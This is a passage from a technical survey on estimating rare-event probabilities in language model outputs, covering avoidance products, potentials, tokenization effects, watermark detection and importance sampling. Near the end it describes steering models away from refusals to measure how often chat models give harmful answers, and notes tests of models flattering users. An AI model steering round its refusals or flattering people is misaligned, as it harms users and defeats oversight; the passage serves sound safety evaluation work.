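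Let W be the product for one text. W lies between 0 and 1, so W² is never larger than W, and the average of W² is at most the average of W, which is 1 − P. The variance of W is therefore at most (1 − P) − (1 − P)², which equals P(1 − P), the variance for counting. The estimate 1 − W has the same variance as W, so with the same number of texts, the avoidance product is never less precise than counting, whatever the model or target. When the target has the same chance at every position of a fixed-length text, all texts give the same product and the variance is zero.

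The guarantee is per text, and avoidance runs can produce longer texts. Counting runs and stopped sums can end as soon as the target appears, but an avoidance run never produces the target, so it must continue until the text ends or reaches the length limit. This adds little work when the target is rare, since most ordinary texts run to the end anyway, but it can multiply the work when the target is common. An avoidance run can stop early if a small error is acceptable. For example, once the running product has fallen to 0.001, the final result must lie between 0.999 and 1. If the target is ever the only possible next token, the product is zero and the result is exactly 1.

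In exchange, one run covers every shorter length limit. Subtracting the running product from 1 after 50 tokens gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that the target appears in the first 50, and the same run gives the estimates for 100 or 200. Rounding can erase very small probabilities. In the number format that most software uses for network calculations, 1 minus 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to 1, so the target would seem impossible. Adding up logarithms with a function designed for numbers close to 1 avoids this.

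The texts must be sampled from the model with the target forbidden. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first is the target with probability 0.5, and the second is the target with probability 0.9 if the first was and 0.1 otherwise. The chance of at least one occurrence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. With the target forbidden, subtracting the product of the probabilities of avoiding the target at each token from 1 gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 for every text. With ordinary sampling, the same formula gives 0.95 half the time and 0.55 the other half, for an average of 0.75. Stopping each text at the first occurrence also gives the wrong average, 0.525.

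Tian found the same kind of error in training methods for speculative decoding. These methods multiply the acceptance rates at successive positions, but they average over the larger model's ordinary text instead of the text that gets accepted. In Tian's two-token example, increasing one setting of the small model raises the expected number of accepted tokens, but the faulty formula shows it falling, so training with that formula would push the setting in the wrong direction.

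Boyd also tested a continuous-time version of the avoidance product. In simulations of a quantity crossing a boundary and returning, the stopped sum sometimes had a higher variance than counting, but the avoidance product never did. Another test measured how long a random walk takes to visit all six points of a network. Both methods reduced the variance by several orders of magnitude, and the better method depended on the network. The avoidance product is the safer default, but the stopped sum uses ordinary texts, so anyone who has saved the target's probabilities can calculate it later and use the same texts for counting.

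### Early tests on sequence models

Boyd and colleagues published an early systematic study of these methods in 2022. The study covers how likely an event is K steps ahead, when it first occurs, whether it occurs before another event, and how many times it occurs within K steps. For each question, they restrict generation to tokens still compatible with the event and correct for the restriction.

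To estimate the chance that an event first occurs at step K, for example, they forbid it for the first K − 1 steps, read its probability at step K, and multiply that by the earlier values of 1 − a. This estimate is unbiased and equals the drop in the running avoidance product at step K. Adding these drops for all steps up to a limit therefore gives the avoidance product's estimate of the chance that the event occurs by then. To estimate the chance that event A comes before event B, they forbid both and add up A's corrected probabilities.

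Four tests used small recurrent networks, an older type of sequence model, each trained on a different dataset: product categories in Amazon reviews, mobile app use, actions in online courses and the characters in Shakespeare's works. These datasets had between 29 and 98 possible events. A fifth test used GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The main experiments took the first five events of a real sequence and estimated the probability that the event found K steps later would first occur at that point, for K from 3 to 11. They used 1,000 sequences for each of the first four datasets and 100 for GPT-2.

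The researchers compared restricted sampling, beam search and a hybrid of the two, allowing each the same number of model calls. Beam search keeps the most probable partial sequences at each step and adds up the probabilities of those it completes, which gives a lower bound on the true value. For K up to 4, the researchers could calculate the true value exactly. For larger K, they used a much larger run of restricted sampling as the reference.

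Errors grew with K. Beam search's errors grew fastest on three of the four small datasets, and the hybrid was the most accurate throughout. Ten times as much computing cut the errors of restricted sampling and the hybrid to about a third, as expected when error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Counting usually found no hits with these amounts of computing, so its typical error was 100%.

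The researchers estimated the probability of an event exactly K steps ahead, with K up to 15, by sampling K − 1 events and averaging the probability of the next one. This had lower variance than counting on all the datasets they compared, but the difference shrank as K grew. At K = 1, averaging is exact because there is nothing to sample. Each further step adds a random draw to the prefix, and averaging over the last event does not remove that randomness.

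A smaller advantage does not always mean a larger error. With 10,000 samples, the median error at K = 100 was 2.1% for Amazon reviews and 15.6% for mobile apps. For online courses, it fell from 15.2% at K = 5 to 5.4% at K = 100. The researchers suggest that the starting events matter less as the sequence continues, so the probabilities approach a common long-run value.

In the study, restricted sampling had a sixfold advantage over both counting and beam search, but on different measures. When GPT-2 continued four different sentence openings, restricted sampling's estimates of when the sentence would end had one-sixth the variance of counting's for the same amount of computing. On Wikipedia text with K = 4 and the largest budget, restricted sampling had a median error of 13%, compared with 82% for beam search. The second result doesn't measure the benefit over counting, and it can't be converted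 into a ratio of variances because beam search has no sampling variance; its error comes entirely from the sequences it leaves out.

### Rarity in the token draw and rarity in the prefix

A target can be rare because it has a low probability after every prefix, or because the prefixes that lead to it are rare. Averaging the model's probabilities removes the noise from sampling the target token, so it helps greatly in the first case. It helps very little in the second, because the rare prefixes still have to be sampled.

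Suppose the model from the two-branch example enters branch B with probability only 0.02, and the target has probability 0.999 after branch B and 0.0001 after branch A. The overall rate is 0.0201, close to the original 0.0209, but averaging now reduces the variance by less than 1% because almost every text gives a value close to the 0 or 1 that counting would give.

| Model | True rate | Variance per text, counting | Variance per text, averaging |
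|---|---|---|---|
| Target has probability 0.02 after every prefix | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Original two-branch model | 0.0209 | 0.0205 | 0.0036 |
| Rare branch makes the target almost certain | 0.0201 | 0.0197 | 0.0196 |

Counting has nearly the same variance in all three models because that variance depends only on the rate. Averaging needs only one text in the first model and about as many texts as counting does in the third. The stopped sum and the avoidance product give the same results here because the target can occur at only one position.

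The third model resembles a chatbot that nearly always declines a harmful request. Its rare failures may begin with a few words of agreement, after which a particular dangerous word is almost certain. That word's probability in the middle of a refusal gives no information about the other path. The network computes the probability of branch B at the first token, but using it requires knowing that B leads to the target, which can't be learned from the target's probability at that point.

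Before a large run, a trial batch can show whether the target is rare mainly because the model seldom generates the prefixes that lead to it, or because the target is unlikely even after those prefixes. If the target already had a high probability just before most of the hits, averaging will reduce the number of samples needed only slightly. A trial without hits cannot settle the question, because it may not include the important prefixes.

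### Similar calculations that give wrong results

Adding up the target's probabilities along a sampled text, without stopping when the target first appears, estimates the expected number of occurrences. A few texts that repeat the target in a loop can push that number far above the probability that the target appears at least once.

Another mistake is to average log-probabilities without first converting each one back into a probability. Software often reports logarithms because the probabilities can be inconveniently small. Averaging the logarithms and then converting back gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average unless all the values are equal. In the two-branch model, the result approaches 0.0017 as more texts are sampled, about a twelfth of the true rate. If top-k or top-p sampling excludes the target after even one prefix, its log-probability there is minus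 infinity and the result is zero.

The target's position also matters. Miller's advice assumes that the model answers in the first token, but many models start with an introduction. Suppose that after a yes-or-no question, the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.3, "No" with probability 0.1 and "I" with probability 0.6. Comparing only "Yes" and "No" suggests that the model answers yes 75% of the time. If 95% of the answers that start with "I" go on to say no, as in "I wouldn't recommend it", the true figure is 33%, or lower if some answers that start with "Yes" also end up saying no.

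Letting the model write until it reaches a clearly marked answer avoids this problem. Adding "Answer:" to an unfinished text also creates a fixed position, but the estimate then applies to the model when its text is interrupted, and it may answer differently when it finishes its own reasoning.

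## Extending probability averaging to phrases and properties of whole texts

The methods described so far assume that a single token decides whether a text is a hit. But a phrase can take ten tokens, and whether a detector finds a watermark depends on every token in the text. Re and colleagues extend probability averaging to these cases with a function called a potential, which assigns every prefix a provisional value for the estimand.

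### Provisional values for unfinished texts

Let f be the value of a complete text, such as 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and let g be the potential. Before generation starts, the provisional value is g(prompt). Each new token changes it, and the change is that token's increment. When the text ends, one last increment replaces the final provisional value with f. For a text of two tokens, the sum is:

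f(text) = g(prompt) + [g(token 1) − g(prompt)] + [g(tokens 1–2) − g(token 1)] + [f(text) − g(tokens 1–2)]

Every provisional value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only f remains. This telescoping sum holds for any potential. It does not change the estimate on its own, because averaging f over sampled texts is still counting.

Replacing each increment with its expected value over the next token improves the estimate. At each prefix of a sampled text, the software multiplies each possible next token's probability by the value of the prefix that token would create, adds up the results, and subtracts the current prefix's value to get the expected increment. If the next token would end the text, the value is f. The estimate from one text is the starting value plus all its expected increments.

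In the two-branch model, the true rate is 0.0209, and the target has probability 0.001 after A and 0.2 after B. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know these figures and guesses values of 0.02 for the prompt, 0 after A and 0.15 after B. The second token determines whether the text is a hit, so the value after it is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Text through A | Text through B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.02 | 0.02 |
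| Expected increment, first token | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.15 − 0.02 = −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Expected increment, second token | 0.001 − 0 = 0.001 | 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| Estimate | 0.016 | 0.065 |

The average is 0.9 × 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.065 = 0.0209, which is correct even though all three guesses were wrong. The variance per text is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0036 for averaging the target's probability and 0.0205 for counting. The network computes the 10% chance of entering branch B for every text, and the potential combines that chance with a rough estimate of where branch B leads. The guess for the prompt has no effect because the first expected increment subtracts it again.

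The stopped sum is a special case in which the potential is 0 until the target appears and 1 afterwards. The expected increment therefore equals the target's probability until the first occurrence and is zero after that. Re and colleagues took the general construction from reinforcement learning, where designers add interim rewards equal to the changes in a potential. These rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

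### Why the guesses cannot cause bias, and what the ideal guess would be

The estimator is unbiased because the single-token argument applies at every position. Given a prefix, the software draws the next token from the next-token distribution, so the actual increment equals the expected increment on average. Replacing the actual increments with the expected ones therefore leaves the long-run average of the whole sum unchanged. The actual increments sum to f, whose average is the estimand. The proof requires the increments' absolute sizes to have a finite expected total, which is always true if the potential has values between 0 and 1 and the texts have a length limit.

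The ideal potential assigns each prefix the average of f over all its continuations. For a target event, this is the probability that the event eventually occurs given the prefix. In the two-branch model, it is 0.001 after A, 0.2 after B and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209 for the prompt. The value at any prefix is the probability-weighted average of the values one token later, so the expected increments are all zero. The estimate from every text therefore equals the starting value, and the variance is zero.

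However, the starting value is the rate the evaluator wants to know, so anyone who had the ideal potential would not need to sample. The practical question is how closely a potential that takes little compute can approximate the ideal one.

### An unbiased estimate with a higher variance

A bad potential still gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance can be higher than with counting. If the evaluator assigns 0.5 after A and 0 after B, texts that go through A give an estimate of −0.049 and texts that go through B give 0.65. The average is still 0.0209, but the variance is 0.044, more than twice that of counting, and nine out of ten texts give a negative probability estimate.

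A natural-looking potential can cause the same problem. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) studies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two models differ. To compute the divergence of model p from model q, one samples texts from p and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under p to its probability under q. Developers often use this measure during training to keep a model close to an earlier version.

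The log ratio for a text is a sum with one term per token. Amini and colleagues replace each term with its exact average over the next token, which is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. In the terms used here, the potential is the log ratio of the prefix. On a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, their method reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, around a mean of 6.76.

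They also presented a theorem that the variance never exceeds that of plain Monte Carlo. Re and colleagues disprove it with two models that generate two-token texts. Model p generates "ax" or "bx", each with probability 1/2. Model q generates "ax" and "bx" with probability 1/4 each, and "bz" with probability 1/2. Both of p's texts are twice as likely under p as under q, so the log ratio is always ln 2, about 0.69, and plain Monte Carlo has zero variance.

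| Text | Sampled terms | Plain estimate | Averaged terms | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.69 + 0 | 0.69 | 0.14 + 0 | 0.14 |
| bx | −0.41 + 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.14 + 1.10 | 1.24 |

The averaged estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is (ln 3)² ÷ 4, or about 0.30. In the plain estimate, a low first term always comes with a high second term, so the two offset each other. Averaging replaces both possible first terms with 0.14, so nothing offsets the variation in the second term.

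The law of total variance guarantees that averaging never increases the variance of a single term. But the variance of a sum also depends on the covariances between its terms, which averaging can increase. The proof by Amini and colleagues gives each position its own independent copy of the text and later replaces all the copies with a single text. This replacement would be valid only if the covariances between positions summed to zero.

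In practice, the potential usually reduces variance. Re and colleagues compared the two estimators of KL divergence on 4,096 combinations of prompts and model pairs, and plain Monte Carlo had the lower variance in only 1.5% of them. For Tülu 3, an open chat model, it had the lower variance in 12.3%. The potential helped most when the two models were similar. It cut the variance to 6–11% of the plain Monte Carlo level between successive training versions of Gemma 2, but only to 86% for a GPT-2 pair like the one in the original test.

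### Mixing two estimators to limit the damage

A weighted mix of the plain estimate and the potential's estimate can guard against a bad potential:

mixed estimate = (1 − α) × plain estimate + α × potential's estimate

For any α fixed in advance, the mix is unbiased because both parts are. It amounts to subtracting α times the difference between the two estimates from the plain one. That difference is a control variate, meaning a random quantity with a known average (here zero) that can cancel some of the noise in an estimate. The variance is lowest when

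α = covariance of the plain estimate and the difference ÷ variance of the difference

where the difference is the plain estimate minus the potential's. With this α, the mix never has a higher variance than the plain estimate, because α = 0 would give the plain estimate itself.

In the KL counterexample, the plain estimate never varies, so the covariance is zero and the best α is 0. In the two-branch model, the bad guesses more than double the variance when used on their own, but mixing them in with the best α, about 0.2, gives a variance 8% below that of counting.

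The best α can also be well above 1. Re and colleagues applied potentials to gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's weights. For the gradients of entropy and Brier loss, the potential alone removed only 2–3% of the variance. With the best values of α, it removed 9% for entropy (α of about 5) and 14% for Brier loss (α of about 11).

An evaluator has to estimate α from samples. Using the same texts to choose α and compute the final estimate can introduce bias, because α then depends on the random errors it multiplies, and these errors no longer average out to zero. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the texts into, for example, five groups. The evaluator calculates α for each group from the other four, applies it to that group, and averages the five results. Each result is unbiased because its α was calculated from other texts, and every text is still used in the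 final estimate.

The same procedure works for potentials learned from data. To choose among several candidates, the evaluator runs a second round of cross-validation within the four remaining groups, picks the candidate with the lowest variance there, and applies it to the group left out.

The guarantee of lower variance holds for the exact α, not for an estimated one. For KL divergence, the potential had increased the variance on 63 prompts, to a median of 1.134 times that of plain Monte Carlo. Fitting α lowered the median for those prompts to 0.974. For entropy, the potential had increased the variance on ten prompts, and fitting α raised their median further, from 1.047 to 1.090.

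### Counting phrases by looking ahead

For a phrase, the most obvious potential is the number of occurrences so far. Its expected increment is zero unless the text so far ends with all but the last token of the phrase, so the method averages only over that last token. Reaching that point is usually the rare event. Re and colleagues tried this potential on 854 single words in texts from GPT-2. The median variance was 0.993 to 0.997 times that of counting, depending on how common the words were.

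Averaging works so well for a rare token that this result may be surprising for single words. The likely explanation is how an occurrence is defined. "Cat" counts as a word only if the next token doesn't turn it into "cats" or "category", so the last draw is the one that ends the word. By then, "cat" has already been generated, and the word is often almost certain to end there.

A better potential uses the probability, at each position of a sampled text, that the model would write the whole phrase from there. Suppose that at one position the three tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it, and the last word then ends with probability 0.9. The position contributes 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0009, regardless of which tokens were sampled next. Adding up these products over all positions gives an unbiased estimate of the expected number of occurrences,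 apart from a complication about tokenization.

Looking ahead takes extra computation. Generating the text already gives the probability of the phrase's first token at each position. For a phrase of L tokens, the remaining tokens take L − 1 more token evaluations, and checking for the end of the word takes one more. The total is L + 1 evaluations per position, compared with one for counting, so a three-token phrase takes four times as much computation per text.

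The main experiment covered 7,647 phrases of one to six words (one to ten tokens) from the English texts of MECO, a dataset of eye movements during reading. The researchers estimated each phrase's frequency from 4,000 GPT-2 texts and used a separate set of four million texts to measure the variance of counting. A phrase's frequency is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of places where a phrase of that many words could occur. Because this is a ratio of two averages, counting and probability averaging both give slightly biased estimates.

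To compare the methods at equal computation, the researchers multiplied the ratio of the variances by L + 1. The result is the fraction of counting's computation that the potential requires to reach the same variance. This fraction had a median of 1.24% and was at most 10% for about three quarters of the phrases.

These figures cover only the 3,700 of 7,647 phrases for which the ratio had a relative standard error of at most 2. The excluded phrases are not a random sample, because the ratio depends on the variance of counting, which cannot be measured for a phrase that never appears in the sampled texts. No phrase of seven or more tokens appeared in the four million texts. Rarer phrases benefited more, so the median for the full set could well be below 1.24%, but this cannot be confirmed by counting.

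A relative standard error of 2 is also a lenient threshold, because it allows a standard error twice the size of the ratio. Replacing each ratio with the upper end of its 95% confidence interval raises the median to 2.56%, and the potential still does better for 95.6% of the phrases. Of the 953 phrases whose ratios had a relative standard error of at most 20%, 95.2% had a confidence interval entirely below 1. The potential's advantage therefore holds for nearly all the phrases that the researchers could measure, even if individual ratios are imprecise.

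Rarity made the biggest difference. The next table covers the 2,831 phrases whose frequency was known most reliably.

| Frequency of the phrase | Number of phrases | Median share of counting's computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 354 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 701 | 0.58% |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 725 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 684 | 13% |
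| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 68 | 71% |

For common phrases, the extra computing can outweigh the benefit. To estimate the expected number of occurrences per text with the same precision, the potential needed a median of 0.79% as much computing as counting across 4,149 phrases. But for phrases that occurred between one and ten times per text, it typically needed 1.24 times as much, because the variance per text fell too little to offset the extra computing. For a one-token word, the potential doubles the computing per text, so the variance must fall by half to break even. A ratio of 1.24 means that it fell by only 38%.

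With 4,000 texts for each method, the potential reached a relative standard error of 20% or less for 79.7% of the phrases, compared with 11.4% for counting. This comparison ignores the extra computing. For phrases of at least four tokens, counting almost never got the error below 50%.

The compute comparison considers one phrase at a time, so it favours the potential over counting when there are many phrases. Counting can search the same texts for any number of phrases without running the model again, whereas computing the potential means looking ahead with new model evaluations for each phrase. For 100 phrases of three tokens each, this takes about 301 evaluations per position.

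### One phrase, many tokenizations

Looking ahead multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in one sequence, but other token sequences can produce the same words. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". A model can write "cab" as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or as three separate letters. The string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all four sequences.

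The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, but the tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, always chooses the same one. Most tokenizers start from single characters and merge pairs in a fixed order of priority, so the standard tokenization isn't always the one a person would expect. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", not "Th" and "ing" (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*). Models are trained only on standard tokenizations, but the softmax gives every token some probability, so they occasionally produce the others. Scoring only the standard tokenization therefore underestimates the text's probability.

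Computing the full sum over tokenizations is rarely possible. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, prove that computing it is #P-hard, a class of problems for which no efficient method is known. Their paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary. Chirkova and colleagues instead estimated the sum by sampling tokenizations of a given text and weighting them. The estimate usually differed from the probability of the default tokenization alone by less than 0.5% in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the text's probability. The gap reached 1.6% on tweets and 2.0% on transcribed speech for GPT-2, and was 1.3% on Basque for the multilingual model BLOOM.

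A gap that is a small percentage of the log probability can still change the probability by a large factor. For GPT-2, the gap on tweets was 0.0307 bits per character. At that rate, the standard tokenization of a 100-character string has about an eighth of the string's true probability. On Wikipedia text, where the gap was 0.005 bits per character, the standard tokenization has about 70% of it.

Most of the probability missed by scoring only the standard tokenization comes from a few unusual words. On Wikipedia text, the standard tokenization had over 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the words, but less than half for 0.7% of them, including "semiaquatic". Geh and colleagues found that Google's Gemma splits "tongueless" into "tongue" and "less" with 52% of the probability, and into the standard "tong", "uel" and "ess" with 47%. In a more extreme case, the standard tokenization of "Hypnopaturist"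 has only 0.04%, so scoring it alone would make the string seem 2,500 times rarer than it is.

Longer texts are also more likely to contain a non-standard tokenization. If each word had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tokenized in a non-standard way, 63% of 1,000-word texts would contain at least one such word. Vieira and colleagues' measurements imply that only about a quarter of texts generated by the smallest GPT-2 model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, use the standard tokenization throughout.

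Newer commercial models do this too. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent each prompt to a model 100 times and looked for identical answers with different numbers of tokens. For Turkish and Swahili, one OpenAI model produced such answers to at least 7% of the prompts. In longer translations into German, once a word had appeared with a non-standard tokenization, it usually kept that tokenization for the rest of the text. An evaluator therefore can't assume that non-standard tokenizations occur independently.

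Counting avoids the problem because it searches the finished text, not the tokens. Re and colleagues combine the two approaches. They compute the potential by looking ahead only along the standard tokenization, then add any occurrences with other tokenizations that appear in the sampled texts. This keeps the estimate unbiased. But if the model mostly writes a phrase with non-standard tokenizations, nearly all of the estimate comes from counting, and the advantage over counting alone disappears.

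### Watermarks and readability

Some target events, such as the detection of a watermark, are not defined by particular words. A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks a text as the work of a particular model. In the scheme that Re and colleagues tested, the software pseudorandomly selects half of the vocabulary as a "green list" at each step and raises the scores of its tokens. A detector counts the green tokens and reports a watermark if they make up well over half of the text. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a 32-token text must contain at least 25 green tokens.

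The ideal potential would be the chance that the detector will eventually report a watermark. Re and colleagues approximate it by treating the remaining tokens as independent draws that are green at a constant rate, which they estimate from other texts. Suppose the detector requires 25 green tokens in a 32-token text, and 20 of the first 24 are green. The text then needs at least five more green tokens among the last eight. With a green rate of 0.7, the binomial formula gives a chance of 0.81. A green token next would raise this to 0.87, and any other token would lower it to 0.65. If the model's actual probability of a green token at this prefix is 0.9, the expected value after the next token is 0.85, so the position adds about 0.045 to the estimate. This calculation requires no further token evaluations.

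The researchers generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts with OPT-1.3B, an older open model, and varied the watermark's strength, the text length and the threshold. Across the 14,366 combinations in which detection was neither certain nor impossible, the median variance was 36% lower than with counting, so about 2,560 texts gave the precision that counting gets from 4,000. The reduction was 44% when the chance of detection was between 0.1% and 50%, but only 3% when it was at least 99%. In 7.3% of the combinations, the potential did not improve on counting. Averaging over only the last token reduced the variance by less than 3%.

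The average number of green tokens was easier to estimate than the chance of detection. Its potential is the count so far, and the expected increase at each step is the probability that the next token is green. The median reduction in variance ranged from 16% to 53% across settings, and variance fell for every prompt.

Another test was to estimate how often stories from a small model, TinyStories-8M, fall into each of 80 narrow ranges of the Automated Readability Index. The index approximates the US school grade needed to understand a text, based on characters per word and words per sentence. The baseline, from an earlier study by Dorman and colleagues, already sampled from altered models to produce stories in the unusual ranges.

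No simple formula gives the chance that an unfinished story will end up in a given range, so Re and colleagues trained two small statistical models to predict it. One was a logistic regression on features such as the numbers of characters, words and sentences so far. The other extrapolated these numbers to the end of the story. Choosing between the candidates by nested cross-fitting reduced the median variance by 12%, about as much as adding 900,000 stories to the study's 6.68 million would have. The baseline's weights are estimates, so neither method is exactly unbiased here.

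Averaging over the last token alone accounted for 8 of those 12 percentage points, because the ranges are so narrow that the last token often determines which one a story falls into. The learned predictions added only about four points.

### What separates the large gains from the small ones

For a phrase, the model's own probabilities are nearly enough to construct a good potential. The phrase specifies every token, so multiplying the tokens' probabilities removes the noise from sampling them and leaves only the variation between prefixes. Rarer phrases usually have more noise to remove. Averaging over the last token alone fails because it removes the noise from that draw but leaves the noise from all the others.

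The outcome of a watermark test depends on up to 200 draws, and many different sequences of draws can lead to detection. The potential has to summarise all the possible continuations using only the number of green tokens so far, the remaining length and a constant rate. Like the readability predictions, it ignores the content of the text, even if the next passage will be so predictable that the watermark can hardly affect it.

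The readability result also has a more demanding baseline than the others. Re and colleagues show that when texts come from an altered model, their correction weights vary, so even the ideal potential no longer reduces the variance to zero.

Judging whether an answer is harmful resembles the readability problem more than the phrase problem. The potential would be a classifier that predicts from an unfinished answer whether the complete one will be harmful. Computing the expected increment requires a value for every possible next token, which could mean running the classifier 50,000 times at each position for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The watermark potential avoids this because it only distinguishes green tokens from the rest. The classifier also needs examples of harmful answers to train on, which are hard to collect by ordinary sampling when such answers are rare.

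## The case for sampling from an altered model and reweighting

Averaging the target's probabilities does not change which prefixes the model generates, so it helps little when the prefixes that lead to the target are rare. Importance sampling generates texts from an altered model that produces these prefixes more often, then multiplies each text's result by a weight that corrects for the alteration.

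### How the weights cancel the alteration

Let p(y) be the probability of a text y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered model, called the proposal. The text's importance weight is p(y) ÷ q(y). If the proposal produces a text ten times as often as the original model does, each copy gets a weight of one tenth. The estimate is the average of weight × f(y) over the texts sampled from the proposal, where f(y) is 1 if y is a hit and 0 otherwise.

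The proof of unbiasedness is short. In the long run, text y makes up a share q(y) of the proposal's texts, so it adds

q(y) × [p(y) ÷ q(y)] × f(y) = p(y) × f(y)

to the average. Summing over all texts gives the true rate. The avoidance product applies the same argument to texts without the target, using a proposal that forbids it.

The cancellation fails for a text that the proposal cannot produce. The proposal must therefore give a positive probability to every hit that the original model can write (the support condition). Applying top-p sampling only to the proposal can violate this condition. Hits that contain an excluded token then never appear, and the estimate stays too low however many texts the evaluator generates. Applying top-p sampling only to the original model does not bias the estimate, because a text that the original model cannot write gets a weight of zero.

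The ideal proposal produces only hits, in the same proportions as the original model. Every hit then has the same weight, P, so a single text gives the exact rate. As with the ideal potential, constructing this proposal would require already knowing P. A good proposal approximates it by making all hits more likely by about the same factor.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance accordingly. Let r be the share of the proposal's texts that are hits, and let D be the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their average. The relative standard error with N texts is the square root of

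[(1 − r) ÷ r + D ÷ r] ÷ N

The first term is large when the proposal seldom produces hits, and the second is large when the hits have uneven weights. If half of the proposal's texts are hits and all the hits have the same weight, sampling 100 texts gives a relative standard error of 10%, whatever the true rate. Counting needs about 100 million texts for the same precision when the true rate is one in a million.

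### Making the rare branch common

Suppose a proposal takes each branch of the two-branch model half the time. Texts through A have a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and texts through B have a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. The software can read the target's probability instead of drawing the last token, and record 1.8 × 0.001 = 0.0018 for branch A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for branch B. These average 0.0209, the true rate, with a variance of about 0.00036, which is about 56 times lower than with counting.

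The benefit is clearest in the version of the model where averaging fails. In that version, the model enters branch B with probability 0.02, but once it does, it almost always produces the target.

| Variance per text | Original two-branch model | Rare branch makes the target almost certain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.0205 | 0.0197 |
| Averaging the target's probability | 0.0036 | 0.0196 |
| Equal branches, counting weighted hits | 0.0052 | 0.0006 |
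| Equal branches, averaging weighted probabilities | 0.00036 | 0.0004 |

Importance sampling reduces the noise from rare prefixes, and averaging removes the noise from the final draw, so the two work well together. In the right-hand column, almost all of the improvement comes from changing how often the model enters branch B.

### Uneven weights in long texts

A text's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models can compound. Suppose that at each position the original model chooses between two tokens with equal probability, the proposal chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the choice has no bearing on the target. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight grows by about 4% with every token, reaching 7.7 after 50 tokens and about 3,500 after 200. At 200 tokens, 10,000 weighted texts are about as informative as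 three unweighted texts from the original model.

One remedy is to use the altered model only for the beginning of each output. If the original model generates everything after the first ten tokens, every later ratio is exactly 1, and the average squared weight in this example stays at 1.5 regardless of length. This works well when an early choice, such as whether to refuse a request, largely decides whether the target output occurs.

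### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often open chat models give harmful answers. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without tricks to get around safety training. Each model gave one greedy answer, always choosing the most probable token, and 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

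| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more can also change which model seems safer. With few answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but after 1,000 answers per request the order reversed. Some of the hits in the right-hand column may be the judge's mistakes. A false alarm in one of every 10,000 answers would give 63% of the requests at least one hit.

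The researchers built a proposal with activation steering, which shifts a network's internal activations during generation, in this case in a direction that makes refusals less likely. Stronger steering produces more hits, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and makes the weights less even. Two other settings limit this effect: how much of the original model's next-token distribution to mix in at each step, and when to switch back to the original model completely.

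They chose the three settings with the cross-entropy method. They generated trial texts under randomly chosen settings, weighted the hits, and picked the settings that gave these weighted hits the highest probability. They ran this trial on 10% of the requests, then used the resulting proposal for all of them.

With 1,000 texts per request, the estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 texts. The researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer texts than counting, and that 500 texts were enough for rates around one in 10,000. They also tested two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts, on two models with 20 prompts for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer fault.

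The evidence is weakest for the rarest harmful answers, where importance sampling matters most. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 reference texts contain one hit on average. The comparison also leaves out requests with no hits in the reference, which biases it. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a request has about a 10% chance of getting a hit and being included. When it is included, its reference rate is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would look like a serious underestimate.

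Much lower estimates have no reference value to check them against. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². This could be right, or the proposal could have produced only hits that the original model would almost never write and missed more likely ones.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

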